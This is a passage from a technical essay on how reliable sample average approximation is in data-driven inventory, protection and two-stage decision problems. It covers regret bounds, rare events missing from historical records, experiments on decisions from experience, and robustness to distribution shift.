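P(relative regret > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−nε² · min(q, 1 − q) / (18 + 8ε)).

In the same example it gives about 69,000 observations. The advantage grows as q approaches 1, because the bound no longer squares the smaller of q and 1 − q. In *Sampling-Based Approximation Schemes for Capacitated Stochastic Inventory Control Models*, Cheung and Simchi-Levi (2019) then proved a lower bound on the number of observations any method needs, which matches the 2015 result apart from constants. But constants matter a great deal to a seller with one observation a week, who would need over 1,300 years to collect 69,000.

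### The exact worst case

Besbes and Mouchtaki calculated the largest expected relative regret exactly, for every sample size. The worst case is always a Bernoulli distribution, where demand is either 0 or 1, so the search over all possible demand distributions reduces to a search over a single number, the probability that demand is 1. Chen and Ma give a short proof, which again goes unit by unit. Both the expected regret and the oracle's cost are sums over units of stock, so the relative regret is a weighted average of the relative regrets on the individual units and cannot exceed the largest of them. Bernoulli demand involves only one unit, so it can reach the regret of the worst unit.

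Let p be the probability that demand is 1. The oracle stocks the unit if p is above 1 − q, and the expected relative regret of SAA is then

(p − (1 − q)) / ((1 − q)(1 − p)) · P(SAA stocks nothing).

If p is below 1 − q, the oracle stocks nothing, and the figure is

((1 − q) − p) / (qp) · P(SAA stocks the unit).

The worst case for q = 0.9 and 20 observations occurs at about p = 0.18. With s = 9 and h = 1, stocking the unit costs 0.82 per period on average, because nobody wants it in 82% of periods. Stocking nothing costs 9 × 0.18 = 1.62, which is 97.6% more. SAA stocks the 18th smallest of the 20 demands, which is 0 if at most two of the 20 periods had any demand. This happens with probability 27.5% (1.9% for no periods with demand, 8.3% for one and 17.3% for two). The expected relative regret is therefore 0.275 × 97.6% = 26.8%.

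With 20 observations, SAA's expected relative regret is no higher than this for any demand distribution with a finite mean. With 100 observations, the worst case falls to 8.1%. The table shows how many observations are needed to keep expected relative regret below a given level when q = 0.9. The figures for particular distributions come from simulations by Besbes and Mouchtaki. The "best possible rule" is a correction to SAA that I describe below.

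| Expected relative regret | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound derived from Levi and colleagues | 5,088 | 7,780 | 13,530 | 29,762 | over 100,000 |
| SAA, exact worst case | 21 | 23 | 42 | 71 | 210 |
| Best possible rule, exact worst case | 14 | 19 | 25 | 50 | 161 |
| SAA, uniform demand | 6 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 25 |
| SAA, exponential demand | 7 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 40 |
| SAA, log-normal demand | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
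| SAA, Pareto demand | 10 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 93 |

The exact worst-case numbers are hundreds of times smaller than those from the earlier bound. This comparison applies the 2015 result to every level of regret, although Chen and Ma note that its proof covers only relative regrets up to 100%. The gap is so large that this limitation hardly affects the conclusion. A seller with a year or two of weekly data can expect to be within 10% of the oracle's cost at q = 0.9, whatever the distribution.

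The worst case is a demand of 0 or 1, rather than one with a heavy tail. Besbes and Mouchtaki explain that heavy tails raise the oracle's cost too, which keeps the ratio down. The log-normal demand in the table varies enormously, yet 40 observations bring the relative regret down to 5%. Exponential demand needs the same number of observations. When the oracle's cost is very large, however, 5% of it may still be a lot of money.

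### Why more observations can make SAA worse

The worst-case regret of SAA does not fall steadily as the sample grows. For q = 0.9 the formulas give:

| Observations | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case relative regret of SAA | 56% | 100% | 49% | 21% | 29% | 27% |

The jumps come from rounding. When demand in each period is either zero or one unit, SAA with up to nine observations stocks the unit if at least one period had demand. With 10 to 19 observations it needs at least two such periods, and with 20 to 29 it needs at least three.

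Consider a product that somebody wants once in 1,000 periods. Stocking nothing costs 0.009 per period and stocking the unit costs 0.999, so the oracle stocks nothing. With five observations, the chance that the sample contains a demand is about 0.5%, and the expected relative regret is 55%. With nine, the chance is 0.9% and the regret is 99%. Regret rises because a single demand in the sample is enough to make SAA stock the unit, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. A tenth observation brings the regret down to about 0.5%, since SAA then stocks the unit only if the sample contains at least two demands. The worst case then becomes the opposite mistake, failing to stock a unit that customers want in about 23% of periods.

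A better rule would balance the risks of understocking and overstocking. With 20 observations, SAA chooses the 18th smallest demand, which has a worst case of 26.8% from understocking and 8.6% from overstocking. For the 19th smallest, the figures are 10.5% and 31.8%. Randomly choosing the 19th with probability of about 0.475, and the 18th otherwise, makes both worst cases 18.9%.

Besbes and Mouchtaki prove that no method has a lower worst case than a suitable mixture of this sort. The best rule mixes two neighbouring order statistics (the k-th order statistic is the k-th smallest observation), except at some small sample sizes, where it uses the smallest or largest observation alone. In their calculations for up to 200 observations, at q = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, one of the two was always the SAA choice. The rule is therefore a small correction to SAA, but it reduces the number of observations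 needed to reach the targets they tested by 17% to 40%.

The seller can stock the weighted average of the two observations instead of tossing a coin. This has the same worst case and, because the cost curve is convex, is never worse for any distribution. For the earlier seller with ten past demands, the weights are about two thirds on the ninth smallest demand, 28, and one third on the largest, 40. The corrected stock is 32, which has a true cost of 17.7 per period instead of 27.

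One disadvantage of the corrected rule is that it can depend on the size of the largest demand, which did not affect the SAA stock in this example. If that demand had been 400 instead of 40, the corrected stock would have been 152. In the simulations, however, the corrected rule did about as well as SAA or better on most of the ordinary distributions tested.

As the sample grows, the advantage disappears. The worst-case relative regret of both rules approaches

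0.17 / √(q(1 − q)n),

so SAA eventually matches the best possible rule, even in the constant. At q = 0.9 and n = 100 this formula gives 5.7%, while the exact figure for SAA is 8.1%, so it is too optimistic for samples of this size.

### How demand near the critical quantile sets the rate

Worst-case regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but regret in typical smooth problems shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The rates differ because the worst distribution changes with the sample size. It has p = 0.18 with 20 observations and p of about 0.13 with 100, and p approaches 0.1 as the sample grows. At p = 0.1 the two choices cost the same and are hardest to tell apart. A seller faces one fixed distribution, and how quickly regret falls depends on that distribution's shape near the critical quantile.

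For smooth demand, Levi and colleagues identified a quantity that affects the accuracy of SAA, the "weighted mean spread". It is the average demand above the critical quantile minus the average demand below it, multiplied by the probability density at the quantile. In large samples,

relative regret ≈ 1 / (2n · weighted mean spread).

The formula includes the spread between the two averages because the oracle's cost is proportional to it. It includes the density because a high density means many observations close to the quantile, which makes the quantile easier to locate. For uniform demand the weighted mean spread is 1/2, so the relative regret is about 1/n, or 1% with 100 observations. For exponential demand at q = 0.9 the weighted mean spread is 0.256, so the relative regret is about 1.95/n. It therefore takes about 39 observations to reach a relative regret of 5%, very close to the 40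 in the simulations.

Chen and Ma cover the whole range between the fast and slow rates with what they call clustered distributions. A distribution is (β, γ, ζ)-clustered if every stock level x within a distance ζ of the oracle's stock x* satisfies

|x − x*| ≤ (1/γ) · |F(x) − q|^(1/(β+1)).

Under this condition, a stock level that covers nearly the right share of demand must be close to the right stock level. When β = 0, F moves away from q at a rate of at least γ per unit of stock, which is true of any distribution whose density is at least γ around x*. When β is larger, F can be flatter near x*, so quite different stock levels can cover almost the same share of demand. Setting β to infinity removes the restriction.

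The proof starts from the DKW inequality. Scale the costs so that s + h = 1, and let η = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

1. With probability at least 1 − α, the gap between F̂ and F is at most η everywhere, so F is within η of q at the SAA stock (ignoring jumps in F).
2. If n is large enough for the SAA stock to be within ζ of x*, the clustering condition applies, and the error in stock is at most (1/γ) · η^(1/(β+1)).
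3. The regret is the area between F and q over that stretch. It cannot exceed width times height, which is (1/γ) · η^((β+2)/(β+1)).

Since η is proportional to 1/√n, regret falls at the rate n^(−(β+2)/(2β+2)). This is 1/n for β = 0, n^(−3/4) for β = 1, n^(−2/3) for β = 2, and 1/√n when β is infinite. The seller does not need to know β to achieve this rate with SAA.

The bound's rate is more useful than its constant, which is loose. For uniform demand between 0 and 1, with q = 0.9 and 100 observations, the proof gives a 95% bound on regret of 0.018, or 41% of the oracle's cost, while the average regret is about 1.1% of that cost.

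No other method can achieve a faster rate across the whole class of distributions. To prove this, Chen and Ma construct two demand distributions that differ only in which end of a short interval has an extra probability of order 1/√n. A sample of n observations cannot reliably distinguish them, but their best stock levels are at opposite ends of the interval. Any method therefore has regret of the stated order, with probability at least one third, on at least one of the two distributions.

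They also tested the theory in simulations with up to 200 observations, averaging over 10,000 samples for each sample size. They used uniform, exponential, log-normal and Pareto distributions, plus two Bernoulli distributions, one with p close to 1 − q and one with p far from it. As a stand-in for β, they measured how much the best stock level changes when the critical quantile shifts slightly, using smaller shifts for larger samples.

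At q = 0.9, this measure ranked the four continuous distributions correctly at every sample size, with uniform demand the easiest, then exponential, Pareto and log-normal. At q = 0.4, it also correctly predicted that exponential demand would be easier than Pareto demand in small samples and harder in large ones. But it did not predict some of the crossings involving the Bernoulli distributions. Chen and Ma also acknowledge that it cannot fully explain relative regret, which depends on the oracle's cost and therefore on the whole tail.

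The simulations also show why the intermediate rates matter in practice. Any distribution with a positive density around x* behaves like the β = 0 case close to x*, so its regret eventually falls like 1/n. With 50 observations, though, the SAA stock may still be far enough from x* to be in a region where F is much flatter, and regret will then fall more slowly than 1/n.

### Costs that are not proportional to the error

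The newsvendor's costs rise in proportion to the number of units short or left over. Real costs may rise faster. For example, a hospital may be able to cover a small shortage of nurses with overtime but need expensive agency staff for a large one. The best decision is then usually no longer a quantile of demand, so proofs that rely on quantiles don't apply.

*Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to general convex costs by comparing slopes. The sample cost curve is flat at the SAA decision, so the true cost curve is nearly flat there too, with a slope of order 1/√n. If the true curve bends upwards at a rate of at least μ, a point with slope v has regret of at most v²/(2μ). The regret is therefore of order 1/(μn).

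Their main theorem concerns a seller who applies SAA afresh in each of T periods, using all the demand seen so far. Regrets of order 1/n add up to order ln T. If the cost curve bends at a rate of at least μ only within a distance w of the best decision, the total regret is at most of order

(ln T)/μ + 1/(μw).

Lin and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order (ln T)/(μw) for straight-line costs. The new bound shows that the width w matters only in the early periods, before SAA has settled near the best decision. Lyu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the new rate in the worst case. They argue that a widely cited 2013 proof of the ln T lower bound may be flawed, because they found a method whose total regret stays bounded on the examples used in that proof.

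The rate carries over to these more general costs, but the insensitivity to extreme demands does not. If the cost is the square of the difference between stock and demand, the best stock is the mean demand. SAA stocks the sample average, and its expected regret is exactly the variance of demand divided by n. If the largest of the ten past demands had been 400 instead of 40, the sample average would have risen from 21.8 to 57.8.

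### Why expensive shortages require more data

The encouraging results so far are all for critical quantiles q of 0.9 or less. As shortages become more expensive relative to leftovers, q approaches 1 and the best stock level moves into the tail of demand, where there are few observations. On average, n(1 − q) observations exceed the critical quantile. With 100 observations, that is 10 at q = 0.9, 1 at q = 0.99 and 0.1 at q = 0.999.

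The table shows the effect on several of the results above. The two bounds are for a relative regret of 10% with 95% confidence, and the row for exponential demand uses the large-sample approximation.

| Critical quantile | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations required by the 2007 bound | 166,000 | 16.6 million | 1.66 billion |
| Observations required by the 2015 bound | 69,000 | 694,000 | 6.9 million |
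| Observations for 5% expected relative regret, exponential demand | 39 | 215 | 1,446 |
| Worst-case expected relative regret of SAA with 100 observations | 8.1% | 44% | 335% |

Even for well-behaved exponential demand, each tenfold increase in the cost of a shortage multiplies the required sample size by five to seven. Cheung and Simchi-Levi's lower bound shows that no method can avoid this dependence on the cost ratio in the worst case.

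The 335% in the last column comes from a product that somebody wants about once in 91 periods, when a shortage costs 999 times as much as a leftover. Stocking one unit costs 0.99 per period on average, and stocking none costs 11. But a third of samples of 100 observations contain no demand, and SAA then stocks nothing.

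## What happens when a rare event is missing from the sample

SAA assigns zero probability to any outcome that is missing from the sample. This matters little for common outcomes, because even a small sample contains most of them, but a rare event is often missing.

### How often a rare event is missing

If an event has probability p in each period, one period passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent periods all do so with probability

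(1 − p)ⁿ.

A flood that comes once a century on average is missing from 74% of 30-year records and 37% of 100-year records. Any rare event with probability p per observation has about the same 37% (1/e) chance of being missing from a sample of 1/p observations, the size at which one would expect to see it once. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p observations, or 300 years for this flood.

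Running the calculation backwards shows how likely an event could be even though it has never occurred in the record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent periods, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its probability per period. After 500 periods without the event, the bound is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. The true probability could be higher, but then 500 periods would pass without the event less than 5% of the time. A 99% bound uses 4.6 instead of 3.

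We can say that p lies below the bound with probability 95% only if we assume a prior, which is a view, held before seeing the data, of how likely each value of p is. Kleywegt and Shapiro calculate a bound of 5.7% for 50 replications without improvement, using a prior that makes all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. This prior only changes the exponent in the formula from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), so the bound without it is almost the same, 5.8%.

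When the event is missing from the sample, SAA sets its probability p to 0, the lowest value compatible with the data. If the event costs 10,000, raising p from 0 to just 0.6% raises the expected loss from 0 to 60 per period.

### The protection problem

In the protection problem, the decision maker each period either pays a sure cost c for protection or goes unprotected and loses L with probability p. The oracle protects if pL is greater than c. Take c = 5, L = 10,000 and p = 0.001. Going unprotected costs 10 per period on average, twice the cost of protection, so protecting is the right choice.

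SAA replaces p with j/n, where j is the number of times the event occurred in n observations. It therefore protects if (j/n) · L > c, which means

j > nc/L.

In the example, c/L is 1/2,000. With up to 1,999 observations, a single sighting is enough for SAA to protect, and from 2,001 to 3,999 it takes two. (With exactly 2,000 observations, one sighting makes a tie.) As protection is the right choice here, the only possible mistake is to decline it, which costs an extra pL − c = 5 per period on average. So

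expected regret = (pL − c) · P(j ≤ nc/L).

| Observations | Sightings needed | Chance that SAA declines protection | Expected regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 61% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 1,999 | 1 | 14% | 0.7 |
| 2,001 | 2 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 3,999 | 2 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 4,001 | 3 | 24% | 1.2 |

Increasing the sample from 1,999 to 2,001 observations triples the error rate. The newsvendor problem showed the same jumps, because the protection problem is a newsvendor problem in which demand is 0 or 1, a leftover costs c and a shortage costs L − c. Its critical quantile is 1 − c/L, or 0.9995. The error rate stays below 5% only from about 10,500 observations onwards, which a planner with weekly data would need 200 years to collect.

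With 500 observations, SAA's estimate of the expected loss is always a multiple of 20, while the true value is 10. In the 39% of samples that lead to the right decision, SAA therefore overestimates the expected loss at least twofold. That overestimate would lead to the wrong decision if the event were rarer. At p = 0.0001, the expected loss is 1, so protection that costs 5 is a waste, but SAA would still buy it after a single sighting. The probability of a sighting in 500 periods would be only 5%, and the expected regret would be about 0.2.

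The expected regret of 3 per period is very unevenly spread. A planner who goes without protection saves 5 in almost every period, for about 1,000 periods on average, and then loses 10,000. Until then, the decision looks right. Collecting data along the way does not solve the problem. If the planner starts with no data and reapplies SAA each period to everything seen so far, the first disaster always comes when there is no protection, because SAA selects protection only after a disaster has appeared in the data.

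When the event is missing from the sample, the size of the loss doesn't affect the SAA decision. If L were 10 million instead of 10,000, the expected loss would be 10,000 per period and protection would still cost 5. SAA would still leave out protection in the same 61% of samples of 500, and the expected regret would be about 6,060 per period.

The rule of three gives the approximate number of event-free periods needed to justify going without protection. The upper bound on p, about 3/n, has to fall below c/L, so n has to be about 3L/c. In the example this is 6,000 periods (5,990 by the exact formula), whereas SAA goes without protection after a single event-free period.

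Most planners face more than one danger. Suppose there are 100 independent ones, each with the same p, c and L as before. On average, 61 of them are missing from a record of 500 periods. A planner using SAA buys protection against the 39 that have occurred and none against the other 61, at least one of which will strike in about one period in 17. Checking the plan against the record won't reveal this gap, because the plan covers every danger that appears there.

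### Gambling before the event, overreacting after it

SAA can err in only one direction in the protection problem with p = 0.001, but it can err in two directions in the three-option example by Kleywegt and Shapiro from the first section.

The three options can be understood in terms of insurance against the rare event, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The first is to sell insurance, which earns 1 in an ordinary period and loses 2k when the event happens. The second is to neither sell nor buy, and it is the best choice. The third is to buy insurance, which costs 2 in an ordinary period and brings in k when the event happens.

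Suppose the event occurs j times in n observations. The average gain in the sample is

(n − j − 2kj)/n from selling, and (kj − 2(n − j))/n from buying.

SAA makes the right choice only if neither is positive, which requires

1/(2k + 1) ≤ j/n ≤ 2/(k + 2).

For k = 1,000, SAA makes the right choice only if the observed frequency lies between 1 in 2,001 and 1 in 501. The true frequency is 1 in 1,001, so the estimate has to be right to within a factor of about two. No sample of 500 or fewer observations leads to the right choice, because the observed frequency is either zero, in which case SAA sells insurance, or at least 1 in 500, in which case SAA buys it. With 500 observations, SAA sells in 61% of samples and buys in 39%.

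SAA's chance of making the right choice rises slowly with sample size, from about 37% with 1,000 observations to 72% with 2,000 and 97% with 10,000.

The example also shows that a crude correction can be as bad as none. If a planner with 499 disaster-free observations added one imaginary disaster to the record, the observed frequency would rise from zero to 1 in 500, and SAA would switch from selling insurance to buying it at twice its fair price. A correction must be about the right size, and the record doesn't contain the information needed to choose that size (see the section on remedies).

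### When late action costs more than early action

In the two-stage problems mentioned earlier, a planner who did nothing in advance can still act once the need is clear, but at a higher price. For example, a company can open an extra warehouse at short notice, but it will pay more.

The protection problem is the simplest case. The early price is c and the late price is L, so λ (lambda), the largest ratio of late to early prices, is L/c, or 2,000 in the example.

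Swamy and Shmoys (2008), in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for 2-stage Stochastic Optimization*, prove the bound already mentioned, which depends on λ instead of the variance. (In two-stage problems the variance can be enormous even when λ is small.) For a planner who chooses d early quantities and wants a cost within a factor of 1 + γ of the optimum, plus a small fixed error, their sample size is of order

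dλ²/γ²,

multiplied by logarithms of the other quantities, including the inverse of that fixed error.

The proof compares the slopes of the sample cost curve and the true one. If an item's early price is w, buying one more unit early adds w to the cost and saves between 0 and λw later, depending on the scenario. The slope of the cost curve in any scenario therefore lies between −λw and w. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the number of observations needed grows with the square of this range, which is where λ² comes from. Once the two curves have almost the same slopes at every point of a fine grid, any decision that minimises the sample curve almost minimises the true one.

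This result covers linear problems, in which the planner can buy fractions of a unit. Charikar, Chekuri and Pál (2005), in *Sampling Bounds for Stochastic Optimization*, prove that a polynomial number of observations is also enough for whole-number decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse. Baveja, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample-Complexity Bounds in Stochastic Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. With m possible early decisions, SAA costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum with probability at least 1 − α if the sample size is of order

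(λ²/ε⁴) · ln m · ln(1/α).

The theorem assumes that costs are never negative, that doing nothing early is free and leads to the highest late costs, and that no early decision reduces late costs by more than λ times its own cost.

Such a bound can ignore the size of the worst disaster because early action can do so little about extreme scenarios that they hardly affect which decision is best. Let Z be the optimal expected cost, and call a scenario extreme if a planner who did nothing early would face a late cost of at least λZ/ε. The optimal early decision costs at most Z, so it can save at most λZ in an extreme scenario, which leaves most of the late cost. Since the total expected cost is only Z, extreme scenarios can have a probability of no more than about ε/λ. An early decision that costs w saves at most λw in each of them, so these savings contribute at most about εw to the average over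 all scenarios. The remaining scenarios have bounded costs, so the proof can handle them with standard inequalities.

Baveja and colleagues keep this split and reduce the required sample size to the order of

ln(m/α) · max(λ²/ε², λ/ε³).

For λ = 2,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about a hundredth of the earlier number, ignoring constants and logarithms.

All these theorems assume that late action remains possible at a known multiple of the early price. If no later payment can undo the harm, the planner has to put a price on the harm itself. A higher price makes λ larger and the theorems' guarantees weaker.

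### Why no method can avoid the cost ratio

In Shmoys and Swamy, in *An Approximation Scheme for Stochastic Linear Programming*, the same two researchers prove that the dependence on λ is unavoidable. Their example has a single item, which costs 1 now or λ later, and which the planner will need with an unknown probability p. Suppose a method promises a cost of at most ρ times the optimum, with a probability of failure of at most α. It must then use at least

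λ · ln(1/α − 1)/(2ρ)

observations, for any ρ from 1 up to λ/2. With λ = 2,000, a method that promises to stay within twice the optimal cost with 95% confidence needs at least 1,472 observations.

The proof sets two possible worlds against each other.

1. In one world the need never arises, so p = 0 and the optimal cost is zero. Any early purchase breaks the promise, because no multiple of zero covers it. In this world every record is clean, so the method must respond to a clean record by waiting, with probability at least 1 − α.
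2. In the other world p is slightly above ρ/λ. Buying early costs 1 and waiting costs more than ρ on average, so waiting breaks the promise.
3. If the sample is too small, a clean record is fairly likely in the second world too. The method then waits, as it must, and fails with a probability greater than α.

The argument applies to SAA and to any other method whose only information about p comes from the sample, however much computing power the method uses.

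The result depends on measuring success as a multiple of the optimal cost. A planner who always buys early needs no data to keep additive regret to at most 1. The payments add up over many periods or against many different dangers, but a planner who can afford them can avoid a disaster without 1,472 observations by paying for protection that may turn out to be unnecessary.

Baveja and colleagues write that they know of no strong lower bounds for their model beyond the standard one of order ln(1/α)/ε². However, the single-item example meets all three of their conditions, so their model also requires a sample size of at least order λ. Their upper bound grows with λ², which leaves a gap between the two bounds. In the protection problem itself, the required sample size grows only in proportion to λ. If L becomes ten times as large and p ten times as small, keeping the same error rate takes about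 ten times as many observations.

Shmoys and Swamy also show that, for a class of problems that includes their example, the dependence on λ disappears if the planner knows how likely each need is and can draw scenarios in which it arises. A planner with a good simulator may be able to do this, but one with only a historical record cannot. Importance sampling, which a later section covers, rests on a similar idea.

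### Why reusing the record does not reveal the event

Standard statistical checks of a decision against the data used to make it cannot detect an event that never occurred in those data.

The bootstrap simulates sampling variation by drawing new samples of size n from the record, with replacement. Each draw is a copy of a past observation, so if the record contains no disaster, neither does any bootstrap sample, and going without protection costs zero in all of them. The bootstrap estimate of the standard error is then also zero, even with ten thousand resamples, and the cost looks certain only because the event is missing from the record.

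Cross-validation divides the record into parts, chooses a decision using all but one of them, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. If the record doesn't contain the event, protection costs 5 in every test and going without it costs 0, so cross-validation favours going without. Setting aside the most recent data as a final test gives the same result. Collecting new data helps only slowly, because 100 new periods have a 9.5% chance of containing the event.

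These checks become useful once the disaster has happened. Suppose it occurs once in 500 periods. About 37% of bootstrap samples then omit it and lead to the opposite decision, which shows clearly that the choice depends on one observation. In five-fold cross-validation, with 100 periods per fold, SAA chooses protection in the four rounds whose training data contain the disaster. In the fifth round the disaster is in the test data instead, so SAA chooses no protection and incurs the full loss. Its average cost over the five rounds is 24 per period, compared with 5 for always protecting and 20 for never protecting.

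If two possible worlds have produced the same record, every calculation that uses only that record gives the same answer in both. The lower bound of Shmoys and Swamy therefore applies whether or not the planner bootstraps or cross-validates. The rule of three does better because it gives an upper bound on the event's probability instead of an estimate, but the planner must first think of the event and estimate the loss it would cause, with no help from a record in which it never occurred.

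### People who learn from small samples

People who know a risk only from their own experience are limited in much the same way as SAA. Psychologists study how such people choose in experiments on "decisions from experience". *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, uses as its motivating example a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents can read this figure, while doctors also have their own patients to go by. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has about an 87% chance of having seen no seizures.

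In the experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of options with real money at stake. Half of them read a description of the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing. In one of the six problems, a small version of a protection problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and losing 32 points with a probability of 10%. Among those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

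When the rare outcome was a prize (a 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 points for certain), 20% of the students who sampled took the gamble, compared with 48% of those who read the odds. The students who sampled therefore did not have a general taste for risk. In both problems, they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less.

Small samples explain much of this. The median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, about seven for each option, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

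Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the same data and argued that sampling error accounts for almost all of the effect. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. Most of the choices contradict this if one uses the true probabilities, but agree with it if one uses the frequencies each student saw. Fox and Hadar also ran a new experiment with 46 students, who remembered the frequencies very accurately. On this view, many people appear to neglect rare events only because they have not seen any.

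Later evidence suggests that sampling error is the largest cause but not the only one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, choices from experience differed from choices from description by 9.7 percentage points, in the direction of giving rare events less weight. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and almost zero when both were risky. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. In those trials, they chose the option with the better average in their own sample, which is the option SAA would choose, 89% of the time, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome.

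In the experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, a gap of 14.8 points remained on average. The two averages come from different sets of studies and problems, so the difference between them does not show how much of the gap small samples explain. But Wulff and colleagues picked out trials in which the observed frequencies were within a tenth of the true probabilities, and still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. The evidence that recent draws count for more is weaker. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine did not, and two found that early draws counted for more.

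Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separately tested four possible causes of the gap: unrepresentative samples, dislike of unknown odds, the way the information is presented, and imperfect memory. Only samples with too few rare events produced a significant gap on their own. When they fitted a model of preferences to the choices, they found signs that the other causes combined produced a smaller gap. Even so, people generally gave the rare events they had sampled more weight than their probability justified.

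How extreme an outcome is also seems to affect people's choices. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants again chose as if rare events happened less often than they did, but the effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme.

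## When the future differs from the sample: a test, and the case of pricing

All the guarantees so far assume that the future follows the same distribution as the past observations. In practice, demand drifts, customers come and go, and competitors change their prices. A small change in the distribution costs a newsvendor little but can cost a seller who posts a price nearly all their revenue.

### Past observations from different distributions

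Besbes and colleagues let each past observation come from its own distribution. The decision maker doesn't know these distributions or the distribution ν of the future outcome, but knows that each past distribution is within a distance ε of ν. An i.i.d. sample is the special case ε = 0. Besbes and colleagues then study the worst-case expected regret under ν, over all possible ν and all past distributions within ε of it, as n grows without limit.

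As n grows, the sampling error vanishes. Any regret that remains comes from the shift, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. With very many observations, the empirical distribution closely matches the average of the past distributions, which I call μ (mu), so SAA ends up with the best decision for μ. For each of the distances below, μ is also within ε of ν. The remaining regret depends on how well SAA's decision does under ν.

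### Three ways to measure the difference

The answer depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. Besbes and colleagues use three distances.

- The **Kolmogorov distance** is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, as in the newsvendor section.
- The **total-variation distance** is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move, over any distance, to turn one distribution into the other.
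- The **Wasserstein distance** is the least average distance that one would have to move the probability. For single numbers, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

Three changes in what customers are willing to pay show how much the distances can disagree.

| Change | Kolmogorov | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer's value falls from 100 to 99.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
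| 1% of customers, who had a value of 10, now have a value of 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Values of 1, 2, …, 100, all equally likely, each fall by 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Wasserstein distance stays small when every outcome moves slightly, for example if all customers become a little poorer. The total-variation distance stays small when a few outcomes move a long way, for example if a new group of customers arrives. The Kolmogorov distance stays small in the second case, and also in the first if the outcomes are spread out, but not if they are all bunched at one value.

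The Kolmogorov distance is never larger than the total-variation distance. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, the Wasserstein distance is at most M times the Kolmogorov distance, because the area between two curves cannot exceed the width times the largest gap.

### A test for when SAA tolerates a shift

The inequality regret ≤ 2Δ from the second section also applies here, where Δ is now the largest difference, over all decisions, between the expected cost under μ and under ν. SAA with unlimited data picks the best decision for μ, so its regret under ν is at most 2Δ. A shift therefore does little harm if it cannot change the expected cost of any decision by much.

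That depends on how the cost of a fixed decision varies with the outcome. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of outcome (a Lipschitz bound), then a shift of ε in Wasserstein distance, meaning that outcomes move by ε on average, changes the expected cost by at most Lε.

Under total variation, only a share ε of the probability moves, but it may move any distance. If a decision's highest and lowest possible costs differ by at most R, its expected cost changes by at most Rε.

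For the Kolmogorov distance, the bound depends on the total variation of the cost function, which is the total size of its rises and falls as the outcome goes from 0 to M. This is not the same as the total-variation distance. A rise of size a at the outcome t adds a · P(ξ ≥ t) to the expected cost, and the shift can change this probability by at most ε. If the total variation is at most V, the expected cost therefore changes by at most Vε.

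| Distance | Condition on the cost of each decision | Regret of SAA with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | Rises and falls add up to at most V | at most 2Vε |
| Total variation | Highest and lowest costs differ by at most R | at most 2Rε |
| Wasserstein | Cost changes by at most L per unit of outcome | at most 2Lε |

Besbes and colleagues test whether the cost is regular in the sense that matches the distance, with the same constant for every decision. If it is, SAA's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. A problem that fails the test may still be safe.

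### The newsvendor problem passes under all three distances

For a fixed stock x, the newsvendor's cost falls steadily from hx to zero as demand rises from 0 to x, then rises to s(M − x) as demand rises to M. This cost has no jumps, its slope is never steeper than the larger of s and h, and its rises and falls add up to at most M times the larger of s and h. It therefore passes all three versions of the test.

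The unit-by-unit argument gives a slightly better bound. Each unit that SAA wrongly stocks or leaves out costs (s + h) · |F(z) − q|, where F is now the distribution function of future demand. SAA got this unit wrong because the past distribution function was on the other side of q. The gap between F and q is therefore no larger than the gap between F and the past distribution function. Adding up the gaps over all units gives at most the area between the two functions, so

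regret ≤ (s + h) · (Wasserstein distance) ≤ (s + h) · M · (Kolmogorov distance).

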